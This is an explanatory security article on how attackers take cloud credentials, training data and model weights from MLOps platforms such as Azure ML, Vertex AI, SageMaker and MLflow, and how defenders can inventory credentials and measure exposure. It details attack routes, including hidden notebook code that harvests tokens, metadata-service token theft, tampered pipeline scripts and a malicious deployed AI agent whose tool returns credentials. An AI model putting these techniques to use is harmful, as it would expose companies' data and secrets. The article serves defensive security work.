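# How attackers take cloud credentials, datasets and model weights from MLOps platforms, and how to stop them

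## What an MLOps platform holds and what it can reach

Machine learning operations, or MLOps, is the practice of turning data into working models and keeping those models running. An MLOps platform is the software or cloud service a company uses for that work, from data preparation through training to deployment. Microsoft sells Azure Machine Learning (Azure ML), and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells SageMaker AI. The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026) reports that Google has changed the name of its platform from Vertex AI to Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, but the security research mostly uses the old name. MLflow is open source, and a company can run it on its own servers.

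Training produces weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. Anyone who copies the weight files can usually run the model without having paid to train it. The platform stores those files or records where they are, and it has permission to read the data used to train the model. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Brett Hawkins and Chris Thompson of X-Force Red, the IBM team that tests clients' systems by attacking them with permission, divide the life of a model into design, development, testing, deployment and management. They point out that one platform can serve all five phases. One break-in can therefore reach the training data, the weights and the live model.

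### Keys, tokens and workload identities

Opening a private file in the cloud requires a credential. A static credential is a key or password that works until someone changes or revokes it. A thief who finds one in an old script may still be able to use it months later, from another country. A short-lived token also gives access to whoever holds it, but it soon expires, which limits how long a thief can use it.

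People get tokens by signing in, but an overnight retraining job has nobody to sign in for it, so it needs its own account, called a workload identity. Microsoft calls this a managed identity, AWS a role and Google a service account. An administrator attaches the identity to a machine and grants it permissions, for example to read one bucket. Datadog Security Labs points out that the alternative, storing long-lived keys on the machine, is insecure and laborious to maintain. Google also creates some workload identities, called service agents, so that its own services can act inside a customer's project.

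A program on the machine gets a token for the attached identity by sending a request to the metadata service, which has an internal address that outsiders cannot reach directly. The program then presents the token to the storage service, which checks what the identity may do. AWS replaces these credentials automatically and offers new ones at least five minutes before the old ones expire, according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*.

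Nobody has to save a key under this arrangement, which removes a common cause of leaks. But almost any process on the machine can get the tokens. On Google Cloud, any process can obtain them by default, even one run by a low-privilege user, according to *Google Cloud Limit metadata server access to specific Windows users or processes* (2021). An attacker who can run code on the machine can therefore obtain them too, and sometimes the attacker does not need to run code. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses the outsider cannot reach, and the metadata service is an obvious target. The short life of a token gives limited protection, because an attacker who still has access to the machine can request another.

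### One model from raw data to endpoint

Suppose a bank wants a model to flag fraudulent card payments, and its payment records are in a cloud bucket. An engineer connects the platform to the bucket through a datastore, which is a saved connection. Microsoft's *Set up authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other services* describes two kinds of datastore access in Azure ML. With credential-based access, the engineer supplies a static credential, such as the storage account key, and Azure ML keeps it in a vault from which other users with sufficient permissions can retrieve it. With identity-based access, the datastore holds only the details of the storage account, and Azure checks the permissions of whichever person or machine asks for the data.

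A data scientist then signs in with a company login and opens a notebook, an interactive document for writing and running code piece by piece, to explore the records. In SageMaker Studio, AWS's notebook environment, the login only gives access to the environment. The notebook runs under an execution role, a workload identity that the customer has set up for SageMaker. This role's permissions determine which data the scientist can read, according to AWS's *Permissions management*, a guide now kept for historical reference. In Azure ML, according to Microsoft, the notebook uses the datastore's saved credential if there is one, and otherwise the identity of the scientist or of the machine. Scientists also paste their own passwords into notebooks. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes an attack in which an Azure ML notebook contained the login to the company's MLflow server in plain text.

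When the code works, the scientist submits it as a training job. The platform starts a group of machines and runs the code there, usually under an identity other than the scientist's. Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* describe different arrangements, both for this job and for the model that it eventually produces:

| Platform | Identity of the training job | Identity of the deployed model |
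|---|---|---|
| Azure ML | The compute cluster's managed identity, unless the scientist chooses to run the job under their own | The endpoint's managed identity |
| Vertex AI | A service agent, unless the customer substitutes its own service account | A separate account that Google manages, unless the customer substitutes its own |
| SageMaker AI | An execution role that the customer supplies | An execution role that the customer supplies, often the same one |

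In Azure ML, a credential saved in the datastore takes precedence over both the scientist's identity and the cluster's when a job reads data. If no credential is saved, the bank can let the cluster read the payment records and give its data scientists no access. Microsoft recommends this arrangement for private data, and it stops scientists from browsing the files. It protects less against anyone who can write a job, including a thief with a scientist's login, because the job's author decides what the code does with the records.

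While the job runs, it sends its settings, accuracy scores and output files to the tracking server. If that server requires a login, the scientist supplies a username and password or a token. Some servers don't require one, and MLflow's documentation advises companies to add authentication to production servers by placing a gateway or a private network in front of them.

The output files, including the weights, go to the artifact store, which is typically another bucket. By default, the MLflow server transfers files to and from the store using a credential that an administrator sets up once. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* lists static access keys and a workload identity as two ways to provide this credential. Scientists then need no storage key, but everyone who can use the server shares its access to the artifacts. A company can instead let scientists write directly to the bucket, which puts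 a storage credential on every scientist's machine. MLflow can also separate teams into workspaces with their own permissions, according to MLflow's *Architecture Overview*, though a company has to turn this on.

After a few dozen runs, someone enters the best version in the model registry, the catalogue from which the bank deploys its models. A registry entry points to files in the artifact store, so reading the registry and copying the weights can require separate permissions. To copy a registered model from SageMaker, Hawkins needed read access to both the platform and the storage behind it, whereas MLflow required only a login to the server.

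Finally, the bank deploys the model to an endpoint, a web address where the payment system sends each transaction and gets back a fraud score. The software at the endpoint fetches the weights using the identity in the last column of the table. On Vertex AI, the default account can read the model's files, and Google Cloud tells customers not to rely on that account for anything more. The bank may later automate the whole sequence. According to Microsoft, an automated pipeline on Azure ML can sign in with a service principal, which is an account for software, and a machine can use its managed identity.

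### Why the permissions are broad

By this point the platform has read raw data, started machines, written logs, stored results and published a model, and each step needs permission in another cloud service. According to AWS, a ready-made policy for SageMaker jobs covers data in storage, experiment tracking with MLflow, model publication, logs, calls to other programs and the management of network connections. A job missing any permission it needed would probably fail partway through.

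Some breadth is unavoidable, but the rest is largely for convenience. The standard SageMaker policy grants what AWS calls "fairly broad" permissions so that customers can do anything they might want to do in the service. AWS adds that the execution role is often the broadest of a customer's SageMaker roles, because many customers use a single one for training, data processing and deployment. However, the standard policy lets a role read and write stored files only if the name of the bucket or file contains "sagemaker" or "aws-glue". A bank's payment records are unlikely to have such a name, so the bank has to widen the role before its first training job can read them. The bank decides how far to widen it, and the quickest choice is to grant access to every bucket.

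Broad permissions are not unique to AWS. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks across the model lifecycle, finds that notebooks and experiment trackers used in development often have permissions broad enough to allow data theft.

### Two ways in

An attack on a platform can start with a stolen user login or with a flaw in the platform itself.

Hawkins and Thompson studied stolen logins, including keys and tokens. In one scenario, an attacker gets a token for Azure ML by tricking a data scientist into approving a sign-in that the attacker started. In another, the attacker finds a key to BigML, a commercial MLOps platform, in a public code repository. In a third, the attacker breaks into the company network and copies Google access tokens from an engineer's workstation. In each case, the victim's own permissions were enough to take models or datasets.

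A login with fewer permissions can still give an attacker broad access, because anyone who can submit a job can in practice run code under the job's identity. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this on Vertex AI in 2024. The attack in Unit 42's *ModeLeak* requires only one permission, the one to create a custom training job. The researchers submitted a job containing their own software, which ran under a service agent and obtained that agent's credentials from the metadata service. With those credentials, the researchers could list, read and export data they should not have had access to, both from storage buckets and from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Google has fixed that specific problem, but in January 2026 the security company XM Cyber described another way in which default settings let low-privileged Vertex AI users take over a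 service agent, this time one that could read chat sessions and stored files.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the platform may not need a login. For example, MLflow before version 3.15.0 had an SSRF flaw that let an outsider reach the metadata service and read its response, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026). That response can contain a token for the server's workload identity. If the server uses that identity to access the artifact store, the outsider can access it too.

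An attacker who phishes the scientist or exploits the unpatched server ends up acting under the platform's permissions. Narrow permissions on the workload identities limit the damage in both cases, whereas stronger sign-in checks would not have closed the MLflow flaw and a patch cannot stop a scientist from approving a fraudulent sign-in. Acting under the platform's permissions also makes a theft harder to investigate. Microsoft notes that Azure's storage logs show which identity read the data. A theft through a training job can therefore appear under the cluster's identity, alongside its ordinary work.

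### What attackers want

Hawkins and Thompson list four motives. A thief who takes a model or its training data saves much of the cost of developing a model. Private datasets, and the documents a company connects to a chatbot so that it can look up answers, may contain personal or medical records. An extortionist can threaten to publish the stolen material unless the company pays. An attacker who wants disruption can tamper with a model to make the service that depends on it unreliable. The list is an informed judgement by people who break into such systems for a living, and they do not say how many incidents each motive accounts for. Hawkins later added that someone with a copy of a fraud model can study it to find inputs it fails to catch, which would worry the bank in particular.

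Public research on these thefts is only a few years old. In 2023 Nitesh Surana of the security company Trend Micro showed that Azure ML had logged credentials in plain text in some of its storage. Unit 42 published its Vertex AI findings in November 2024. Hawkins and Thompson followed in January 2025 with MLOKit, a tool that lets testers simulate theft from three platforms, and Hawkins extended the work to SageMaker and MLflow later that year. In 2026 Unit 42 studied AI agents deployed on Google's platform and again found a service agent with excessive default permissions. The MLflow flaw became public on 2 August 2026, and attackers were targeting it within hours of its receiving an official identifier on 17 August, according to Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026).

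## Listing the credentials a platform stores and the identities it lends

An attacker who signs in as one of the bank's data scientists can copy any key or password that colleagues have saved where that scientist can read it. The attacker can also run code on the platform's machines and use the workload identities attached to them. A search for passwords will not find those identities, so an inventory has to list them as well as the saved credentials.

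Each entry should record where the credential is, how long it works, who can obtain it and what it gives access to. It is hardest to establish who can obtain it, because that includes everyone who can change the code that runs under an identity. Azure ML is a good example because several security companies have published what they took from it and Microsoft has replied.

An Azure ML inventory is naturally organized by workspace, the area where a team keeps its data connections, notebooks, jobs and models. Surana explains that every workspace depends on a storage account, a key vault and a monitoring service, and can also have a container registry, which stores packaged software for jobs and endpoints. A storage account is Azure's unit of cloud storage and can hold both buckets and shared folders.

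### Datastores and other saved connections

The defender starts by listing the datastores. Some may be unfamiliar, because Azure ML creates several by default for the workspace's own storage. For each one, the defender records whether it stores a credential or uses the identity of whoever requests the data.

NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, published in January 2025, lists the credentials that the company's testers could extract from datastores:

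| What the datastore connects to | Credentials it may hold |
|---|---|
| Blob storage (Azure's buckets) or a file share | Storage account key, shared access signature |
| Data Lake Storage, first or second generation | Service principal's credentials |
| Azure SQL database | Service principal's credentials, database user's login |
| PostgreSQL or MySQL database | Database user's login |

These credentials differ greatly in how much access they give. A storage account key gives access to all the data in the account and to its configuration. A shared access signature is a signed token that its issuer can limit to certain files and dates. A service principal can do whatever its roles allow, which may include work unrelated to machine learning, so the defender has to look up those roles separately.

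Some keys are hard to avoid. In 2023 Surana noted that datastores for Azure file shares accepted only a saved credential. According to Microsoft's *Create an Azure Machine Learning compute instance*, the workspace's storage account must still permit access by key before anyone can create a compute instance, the managed machine where a data scientist runs notebooks. A bank that uses compute instances should therefore expect to find at least one storage key in its inventory.

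Access to the saved credentials has changed over time. Azure's Reader role is meant to let people view a workspace without changing it. At the Disobey security conference, Aled Mehta and Christian Philipov showed that a Reader could retrieve storage keys and service principal secrets from datastores. Microsoft appeared to have fixed this by the time NetSPI examined it, but NetSPI found that a Reader could still get the key to the storage account that holds the workspace's notebooks, and could use it to edit a notebook and so run code. Microsoft corrected the permissions after NetSPI reported the problem.

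The fix applied only to Readers. Anyone with write permissions on the workspace could still retrieve every type of credential in the table, and NetSPI released a tool that automates the retrieval.

Microsoft's documentation does not match this account. In April 2026, *Manage access to Azure Machine Learning workspaces* still listed datastore credentials among the things a Reader can view, and the edition for Azure in China had the same wording in June. The text may be out of date, or Readers may have a way to get the credentials that NetSPI did not test. The bank can check by signing in with a Reader account and trying to retrieve a saved key from a test datastore.

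Many people who use a workspace have write access. The built-in role for data scientists allows every action except creating or deleting machines and changing the workspace itself. A company can write a narrower role, but Microsoft says that people who use storage from interactive notebooks still need permission to list the storage account's keys, and that people who submit jobs need permission to read the secrets of environments, the software packages in which jobs run. The bank should assume that every data scientist can read the saved keys unless it has tested its roles and found otherwise.

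NetSPI points out that code in a notebook can query the datastores directly with their saved credentials, so an attacker can use a key without reading it. An attacker who copies the key can keep using it after the bank has disabled the stolen login. The compute cluster's managed identity should also be listed among the identities that can read the credentials, because Microsoft uses it to fetch datastore connection details from the key vault.

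Datastores are only one kind of saved connection. The inventory should also cover:

- **Workspace connections**, which link the workspace to other services. Microsoft gives each one an authentication type, an expiry time and a setting that shares it with everyone, all of which help to fill in the entry.
- **Attached machines.** When a team connects a Databricks service, a Hadoop cluster or a virtual machine of its own, Microsoft's configuration format has fields for an access token, an administrator's password or a private key.
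- **The container registry.** If Azure ML creates the registry automatically, it also enables the registry's administrator account.
- **Endpoint keys.** An application can call a deployed model with a static key, which gives access to the model's answers but not to its weights.
- **Remote login keys.** Administrators can allow remote logins to machines over SSH, a protocol that uses its own pairs of keys. Microsoft notes that Azure's roles do not govern this access, so removing a scientist's role may leave a working key behind.

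### Notebooks and environment variables

IBM's testers have carried out for clients the attack in which Hawkins took an MLflow login from an Azure ML notebook. The attacker phishes an employee, gains higher privileges on the company network and takes a data scientist's Azure ML credentials from a workstation. The attacker opens the notebook with those credentials, then uses the login in its code to enter the tracking server and download models from its registry.

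The MLflow server in this attack had its own username and password. A review of Azure roles would show who could open the notebook, but not that the notebook gave access to a second system full of models. To find that out, the defender has to read the notebooks or run a program that searches them for secrets.

The search should cover notebook outputs as well as code, because a notebook file stores each cell's output next to the code that produced it. If a scientist printed a password to check it and later deleted the line from another copy, the first copy still contains the line and its output. The search should also cover scripts and code repositories, where teams often keep training code.

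Passwords that are not in the code are often in environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts. Hawkins reports that environment variables on training machines frequently include credentials for other systems, such as an MLflow server or the company's data lakes. Hawkins bases this judgement on IBM's client work and gives no count. The machines may also hold keys to outside services and copies of the training data.

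Hawkins reached such a machine without a SageMaker login, using a token that someone had left on a shared drive. The token was for Azure DevOps, a service that stores source code, and it allowed Hawkins to change the code of a training project. When automation or a member of staff fetched the new version and ran it on SageMaker, Hawkins gained control of the machine and could read its environment variables. Anyone who can change the code a machine runs can therefore obtain a password stored in those variables.

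In Azure ML, the defender should look for variables in job definitions and in the custom applications that users install on compute instances. They should also check setup scripts, since Azure ML can run one when it creates an instance and another each time the instance starts. On a compute instance with a managed identity, Azure itself sets some variables, including the address of a local token service and a secret that programs present to it. A defender who finds those values should record the managed identity they give access to.

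### Logs and leftover files

Credentials can also end up in places where nobody chose to save them. Surana found several such places in 2022 while studying how an Azure ML compute instance connects to the workspace's file share. The instance used the storage account key as the password, and the connection command contained it in plain text. A startup log recorded the command, and the machine's authorization log did too because the command ran with administrator rights.

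After Surana reported this, Microsoft masked the key in the logs. Surana then examined the fix and found the same key in the settings files of two agents, background programs that Microsoft installs to manage the machine. That made four copies of the same static credential on one compute instance.

When a user closed a terminal session in the browser, the web server on the compute instance wrote an address containing the instance owner's token to a different log. The token lasted about 90 minutes on average, and during that time another user who could read the log could impersonate the owner.

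Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Azure Machine Learning Service Cleartext Storage of Credentials Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023) lists a report to Microsoft on 23 August 2022 and publication on 24 February 2023. Microsoft fixed the issues, tracked as CVE-2023-23382. Surana checked again after the fix and found no storage key in any file on the instance. The owner's token no longer reached the machine.

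Surana's *Uncovering Azure's Silent Threats* describes another flaw, in which one of Microsoft's agents let other machines on the same private network read a compute instance's service logs without logging in. Those logs could include administrator commands that a user had typed, which sometimes contain passwords. Microsoft also fixed this flaw, under CVE-2023-28312.

These fixes stop new leaks from the same sources, but they don't remove copies of keys that have already leaked. Surana found that developers were asked to share logs from the same startup folder in a public GitHub discussion about an earlier Microsoft service. If the bank had a workspace before February 2023 and has never changed its storage key, an old support ticket or log archive may still contain a working copy of the key. The inventory should therefore record the date each static credential was last changed.

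Current job logs also need checking, because they contain whatever the code prints. Temporary files can outlast the job that created them. In tests for the same 2023 talk, Surana escaped from a job's container, the isolated environment it ran in, and left a file on the host machine. After Surana deleted the job, a new job in the same workspace sometimes ran on the same machine, and the file was still there. Surana found no machines shared between customers, so leftover files were exposed to colleagues and to anyone who had taken over a colleague's account.

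### The shared folder

Azure ML mounts the same file share as a folder on every compute instance in a workspace. Compute instances and clusters use the share for data, models and notebooks, according to Microsoft's *Network traffic flow when using a secured workspace*. Each compute instance belongs to one person, but all users of the workspace share these files and can open and change each other's notebooks. Microsoft intends this as a way for teams to collaborate.

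NetSPI showed that anyone with read and write access to the storage account can also edit the notebooks, even if they have no role in the Azure ML workspace. An administrator might give a contractor that access to upload files, without intending to give them any part in machine learning.

NetSPI then showed how an attacker can get credentials by editing a colleague's notebook. The attacker adds a block of code and marks it so the editor hides both the code and its output. When the colleague or a schedule runs the whole notebook, the added code runs on the colleague's compute instance and requests a token.

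A setting called single sign-on determines whose token the attacker can get. When it is enabled, code on the instance can act as the instance's user without a new login, so the attacker gets the colleague's token by default. If the instance has a managed identity, the attacker can also request a token for it, whether or not single sign-on is enabled. If the colleague has write access to the workspace, the attacker can use the colleague's token to retrieve the credentials saved in the datastores.

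An attacker with write access to a folder can thus get a database password. Surana had already concluded from the shared design in 2023 that if an attacker compromises one user, one compute instance or the file share, the company should consider the whole workspace compromised.

For the inventory, the defender needs to list everyone who can write to the workspace's storage account. An Azure administrator can assign roles on a single resource, a resource group or a whole subscription, which contains the resource groups. A role assigned on a group or subscription also applies to the resources inside it, so the list has to include people who get write access this way. It also has to include anyone who holds the storage key or a shared access signature that permits writing, since both work regardless of the holder's role.

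### Compute identities

An Azure ML workspace lends out several identities, some of which are easier for an attacker to use than others. The defender should list the identities of the workspace itself and of each compute cluster, compute instance and endpoint, along with the identity of each compute instance's owner where single sign-on is enabled. On Vertex AI, the list must include Google's service agents.

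Microsoft gives the workspace's own identity access to all keys, secrets and certificates in the workspace's key vault, and lets it read and change files in the storage account. Until 19 November 2024, Azure also made this identity a Contributor to the surrounding resource group, a role that allows changes to nearly everything in the group. Newer workspaces use a narrower role, Azure AI Administrator, which still covers every management action on storage accounts and key vaults. Older workspaces keep the broader role until someone converts them, so each workspace's creation date is worth recording. Microsoft says users cannot obtain this identity's token.

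Code can obtain tokens for compute identities, whose permissions depend on what an administrator has granted. A cluster can have several customer-created identities, and a job's author can choose among them, so recording only the default identity would miss the others. The customer can also attach one identity to many machines, and an attacker who controls any of them gets that identity's permissions.

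In 2025 Orca Security showed how someone outside the workspace could reach these identities through storage. Its researcher created an account whose only permission was to read and write one workspace's storage account. The workspace ran a pipeline, a series of automated steps, on a schedule. The storage account held the small scripts that Azure ML used to launch each step. The researcher replaced one of these scripts, and the replacement executed on a compute instance at the next scheduled run.

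In the first test, the script read a secret from the workspace's key vault and printed it. The researcher collected the secret from the job's log in the same storage account. For another test, the researcher gave the compute instance a managed identity with administrator rights over a second vault unrelated to the workspace. The script read a secret from that vault too.

The most serious result came from single sign-on. The compute instance had a system-assigned identity, which Azure creates for a single resource. When the script requested a token without specifying that identity, it received a token for the user who had created the instance. This was the researcher, who held the Owner role on the whole subscription. The script used the token to make the low-privilege account an Owner as well.

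This result is a worst case, because an instance created by an ordinary data scientist would have yielded much less. It still shows that the inventory must name the owner of each compute instance and list that person's roles across Azure. Orca also suggested that a compute instance's system-assigned identity has the Azure AI Administrator role. Microsoft documents that role as belonging to the workspace's own identity and tells administrators to grant a compute instance's identity the access it needs. A defender should check the actual role assignments instead of relying on either description.

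### The dispute over the security boundary

Orca reported its finding as a privilege escalation vulnerability. Microsoft replied that the behaviour was intended, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the compute instance. On that view, the researcher's account could already run code, so no security boundary had failed.

Orca objected that the second vault was outside the workspace, so the attack had crossed a security boundary even if storage and workspace formed a single one. Microsoft could answer with its rule that a customer who attaches an identity to a machine gives whoever controls that machine access to everything the identity can reach. The rule is consistent, but it is a poor guide for an administrator deciding whether to let someone upload files, because a storage role does not look like permission to run code under another identity. NetSPI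 had remarked in January that this effect was less well documented than the sharing of notebooks between workspace users. Orca also obtained its results with settings that Microsoft supports, including single sign-on, which was on by default.

Microsoft has since changed both the documentation and the product. It now warns customers not to grant access to a workspace's storage account to anyone who should not have access to the workspace's machines or identities. Microsoft explains that people with this access can change code that runs in the workspace and so reach its data and credentials. An inventory should therefore list everyone who can write to the storage account as someone who can run code in the workspace.

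Azure ML now runs scheduled jobs from a snapshot, a copy of the code for each step, so later edits in storage do not affect existing jobs. Orca Security says this essentially fixes the vulnerability it reported, but it still advises customers to restrict write access because altered files could affect future jobs. Orca describes the snapshots as covering pipeline components. A notebook that a scientist opens from the shared folder is not a pipeline component, and nothing in Microsoft's current warning suggests that NetSPI's method has stopped working.

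Microsoft also told Orca that a future version of the service's API would disable single sign-on by default. By early 2026, Azure ML already disabled it when an administrator created a compute instance for someone else and added a setup script or custom application. Only the person assigned the instance can enable it. Without this restriction, an administrator could plant a script and use it to act as that person. Microsoft's *az ml compute* commands can also enable or disable single sign-on for each instance, though this option was still in preview in March 2026. Defenders should check every instance, because some may have been created under different defaults.

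### Five entries from the bank's inventory

Suppose the bank's workspace has 12 data scientists and two administrators. Three contractors upload data, for which an administrator has given them read and write access to the workspace's storage account. They have no role in the workspace. The payment records are in a separate storage account, and the bank has followed Microsoft's advice to let only the training cluster read them. The inventory might include these five credentials:

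| Credential | Location | Lifetime | Who can obtain it directly | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key to the workspace's storage account | A default datastore | Until someone changes it | Data scientists and administrators | Notebooks, job logs and model files, to read or change |
| Login to the MLflow server | A notebook in the shared folder | Until someone changes it | Data scientists, administrators and contractors | Experiments and models on the tracking server |
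| Password to the customer database | An environment variable on the training cluster | Until someone changes it | Anyone who can submit a job or change its code | Every table the database user can read |
| Token for the cluster's managed identity | Issued to code that runs on the cluster | Short, but the code can request another | Anyone who can submit a job or change its code | The payment records |
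| Token for the head of data science | Issued to code on that person's compute instance, through single sign-on | Short, but the code can request another | Anyone who can edit a notebook that the head runs | Everything the head's roles allow in Azure |

The contractors appear by name in only one row, but they can edit notebooks, so they can also get the token in the last row. They can add hidden code to a notebook and wait for the head of data science to run it. The head has write access to the workspace, so the token lets the contractors retrieve the storage key and submit a job to the training cluster. Code in that job can read the database password and the payment records. The three contractors, whom the bank never admitted to the workspace, can therefore obtain all five credentials, and so can anyone who steals one of their logins.

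The bank should add the contractors to every row and note the route beside their names. For each person in the fourth column, it should likewise check what that person can edit, who runs it, and what the code could obtain when it runs. The bank should also give the storage key more attention than its row suggests. The key opens no payment records, but if the storage account accepts connections from outside the bank's network, anyone who finds the key in an old log can edit the same notebooks and follow the contractors' route without an account at the bank.

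## Measuring how much data those credentials open

The inventory records what each credential opens by itself. An attacker usually starts with one credential and uses it to get others, so the defender also needs to total the data that can be reached from each starting credential. The reach of a compromise is everything the attacker can eventually read. It includes the data that the stolen login can read, the data opened by stored credentials and workload identities that the login can obtain, and whatever the secrets found in that data open in turn.

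A defender can calculate the reach of one login as follows:

1. List the data that the user's own permissions open.
2. Add the data behind every saved credential the user can retrieve, such as the keys in datastores.
3. Add the data that each workload identity can read, for every identity under which the user can run code.
4. Search all of this data for keys, passwords and tokens, and add what they open.
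5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each new credential until a round adds nothing.

Each bucket counts once, however many credentials open it. The total is an upper limit on what the attacker could read, and the attacker may copy much less. For example, moving 40 terabytes (TB) over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes almost four days, and someone may notice the transfer in that time.

On Google's platform, an access review that looks only at people's roles can miss most of the data, because a training job reads with its own identity's permissions instead of the scientist's, as Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* confirms.

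The default identity is a service agent with a role on a whole project, the container in which a Google Cloud customer groups its resources and permissions. Google Cloud notes that the role's permissions can include read access to all the storage and BigQuery data in the project. Resources inherit the project's permissions, so a service agent with this access can read a new bucket as soon as someone creates it. Removing readers from the bucket's own access list does not remove the inherited access.

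A service agent's access can also extend to other projects. If a team keeps its training data in a different project, it has to give the service agent read access there, so a defender should search the company's other projects for the same account. The permissions page in Google's console shows service agents only if an administrator ticks a box to include roles that Google assigned, so a quick look may miss them.

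### What a training job can read

ModeLeak, the 2024 attack that began with permission to create a custom training job, shows how large the difference can be. The job ran in a separate project that Google manages, under an identity called the Custom Code Service Agent. Unit 42 found that this identity could read every storage bucket and BigQuery table in the customer's project. It could also create, change and delete buckets and list all the customer's service accounts.

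The researchers also found details of Google's internal software repositories in a setup script on the job's machine, and downloaded packages from them that their original account could not open. They could not tell how much more was available, because Google sets permissions separately for each repository.

Unit 42 reported that Google had made fixes to "eliminate these specific issues", but did not describe them. The fixes appear to have left the service agent's access to data in place. In July 2026, Google Cloud still named the Custom Code Service Agent as the identity for custom training code, with permission to read and change data in storage and BigQuery. Google also warned that the right to create custom jobs "effectively grants editor-level access" to those services. The platform's predefined editor role includes that right.

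*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), from XM Cyber, describes another route to the same service agent, through Ray, a software library that spreads a large computation over many machines. When a customer starts a Ray cluster on Vertex AI, the platform attaches the Custom Code Service Agent to the head node, the machine that coordinates the rest. A user with the Vertex AI Viewer role could follow a link in Google's console, get a command line on that machine with full administrator rights, and obtain the service agent's token. With that token, a user whose role was meant only for viewing Vertex AI could read and write data in storage buckets and BigQuery.

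A company should assume that anyone who can create a custom job or view a Ray cluster in its project can reach all the project's buckets and BigQuery tables, unless a test in that project shows otherwise.

The Ray test also showed that a token's scope can limit how much data it opens. A scope restricts which services a token works with, whatever the account behind it may do. The Custom Code Service Agent's role allows it to obtain tokens for other service accounts, which would add all their data to the reach, but when Shparaga and Hasson tried this with the token they had taken, its scope blocked them. Data therefore belongs in the total only if both the account's permissions and the token's scope allow someone to read it. A defender who counts by permissions alone may overstate the reach, though that is safer than leaving the service agent out.

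### What a deployed AI agent can read

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides which tools to use, for example to look up a record or send a message. Agent Engine is the part of Vertex AI that hosts these agents for customers. By default, a hosted agent ran under another of Google's service agents, the Reasoning Engine Service Agent.

In Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026), researchers built an agent with Google's development kit and gave it a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. Whenever someone called the agent, it returned a token for the default identity. This token let the researchers read all the data in every bucket in the customer's project.

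The researchers deployed the malicious agent themselves, so their test shows what such an agent could read but not how an outsider would get one into a company. Unit 42 suggests that an attacker could share an agent publicly as a productivity tool and wait for companies to deploy it.

The storage permissions that Unit 42 lists allow reading but not writing. The token's scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not narrow them. However, the service agent had no permissions in those services by default, so the token could not open a company's email or shared documents unless an administrator had granted access. The token did open some of Google's restricted software repositories and the storage that held the agent's deployment files. One of those files named another restricted bucket, which the researchers tried but failed to open.

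Shparaga and Hasson had taken over the same service agent, and they report exactly the same storage permissions as Unit 42. They also list permissions to read chat sessions and memories (information an agent keeps from one conversation to the next). Two teams at different companies found the same access, so it is unlikely that either tested an unusual configuration.

XM Cyber's main contribution is to show who could do this. The attacker in its test needed permission to update an existing agent. Shparaga and Hasson put code inside a currency conversion tool, and the code ran when someone used the tool. An update normally passes through a storage bucket, but they found that a public bucket in any account would do. A user whose own permissions opened none of the project's buckets could therefore read all of them.

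Google responded differently to the two companies. It told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended", but passed the report to its product team to decide whether to change anything. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses, and advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account. Google also changed the deployment procedure in its development kit, so Unit 42 cautions that its original demonstration may no longer run as written. Neither company reports that Google reduced the default permissions.

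Google and the researchers agree that the access exists. Google regards it as part of the design, while the researchers object that customers do not expect a minor permission to open so much. The calculation includes the data whichever side is right.

As a narrower alternative, Google now lets developers give each agent its own identity at deployment, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. By default, this identity can use models and the agent's own logs, sessions and memories, and the customer has to grant any other access. Google also ties the identity's tokens to the environment where the agent runs, so an attacker who copies one normally cannot use it elsewhere. Malicious code inside the agent could still use the identity, so the defender has to count whatever access the customer has granted it.

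Customers have to choose this option. Agents set up with service accounts still run as either the Reasoning Engine Service Agent or an account the customer supplies, and they can use everything that account can access, according to Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*. Google Cloud's *Service agents* confirms that the Reasoning Engine Service Agent's role applies to the whole project. A company with several agents may have a mix of old and new identities, and the console lists each agent's identity.

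An agent may also expose other agents' data. In Dialogflow CX, a Google service for building chatbots, custom code from every agent in a project ran in one shared environment. The security company Varonis found that an attacker with basic permissions could edit one agent's code and overwrite files in that environment. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reports that this could give the attacker control of the other agents, along with their chat logs and credentials. Google patched the flaw between April and June 2026. On any platform where one agent can change an environment it shares with others, the defender should add up the data of all the agents in it.

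### A leaked key with no workload identity

IBM's BigML scenario is much simpler. It starts with a key in a public code repository, which Hawkins and Thompson show is enough to list and download an organization's private datasets from BigML. The attacker doesn't need to run a job or take over another identity. The researchers demonstrated what a leaked key allows and do not report a theft from a BigML customer.

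A key's reach is the set of datasets it can read, plus anything that secrets in those datasets open. The calculation here usually ends after the first step, listing the datasets. BigML customers can create alternative keys with access to only some resources, so two keys from the same organization can have very different reach. After a leak, the defender needs to know which key was in the repository.

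A BigML key also doesn't expire, so one that leaked three years ago may open datasets the organization has uploaded since, unless someone has revoked it. The tokens in the Vertex AI attacks opened more data, but the attacker could keep reading it only while controlling the job or agent.

### What the data may contain

The number of terabytes exposed is a poor measure of harm, because a small table of names and diagnoses can matter more than a large archive of test images. Training data may include personal and health records, and Hawkins and Thompson note that a coding assistant's training data may also include credentials. Programmers sometimes leave passwords in source code, and a company that trains an assistant on its own code can copy those passwords into the dataset.

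A training set of a few gigabytes might contain the password to a customer database many times its size, so the search for secrets should cover the training data as well as notebooks and logs.

Retrieval data, the documents that a chatbot consults, needs the same attention. The most useful documents are often internal, such as contracts, support cases and staff instructions, and any of them could contain a password. Vertex AI has a separate service agent for retrieval. According to Google Cloud's documentation, this agent's role covers the project's storage buckets and BigQuery tables as well as the documents users have imported. Unit 42 and XM Cyber do not describe taking this agent's credentials, but it belongs in the inventory because its permissions are so broad.

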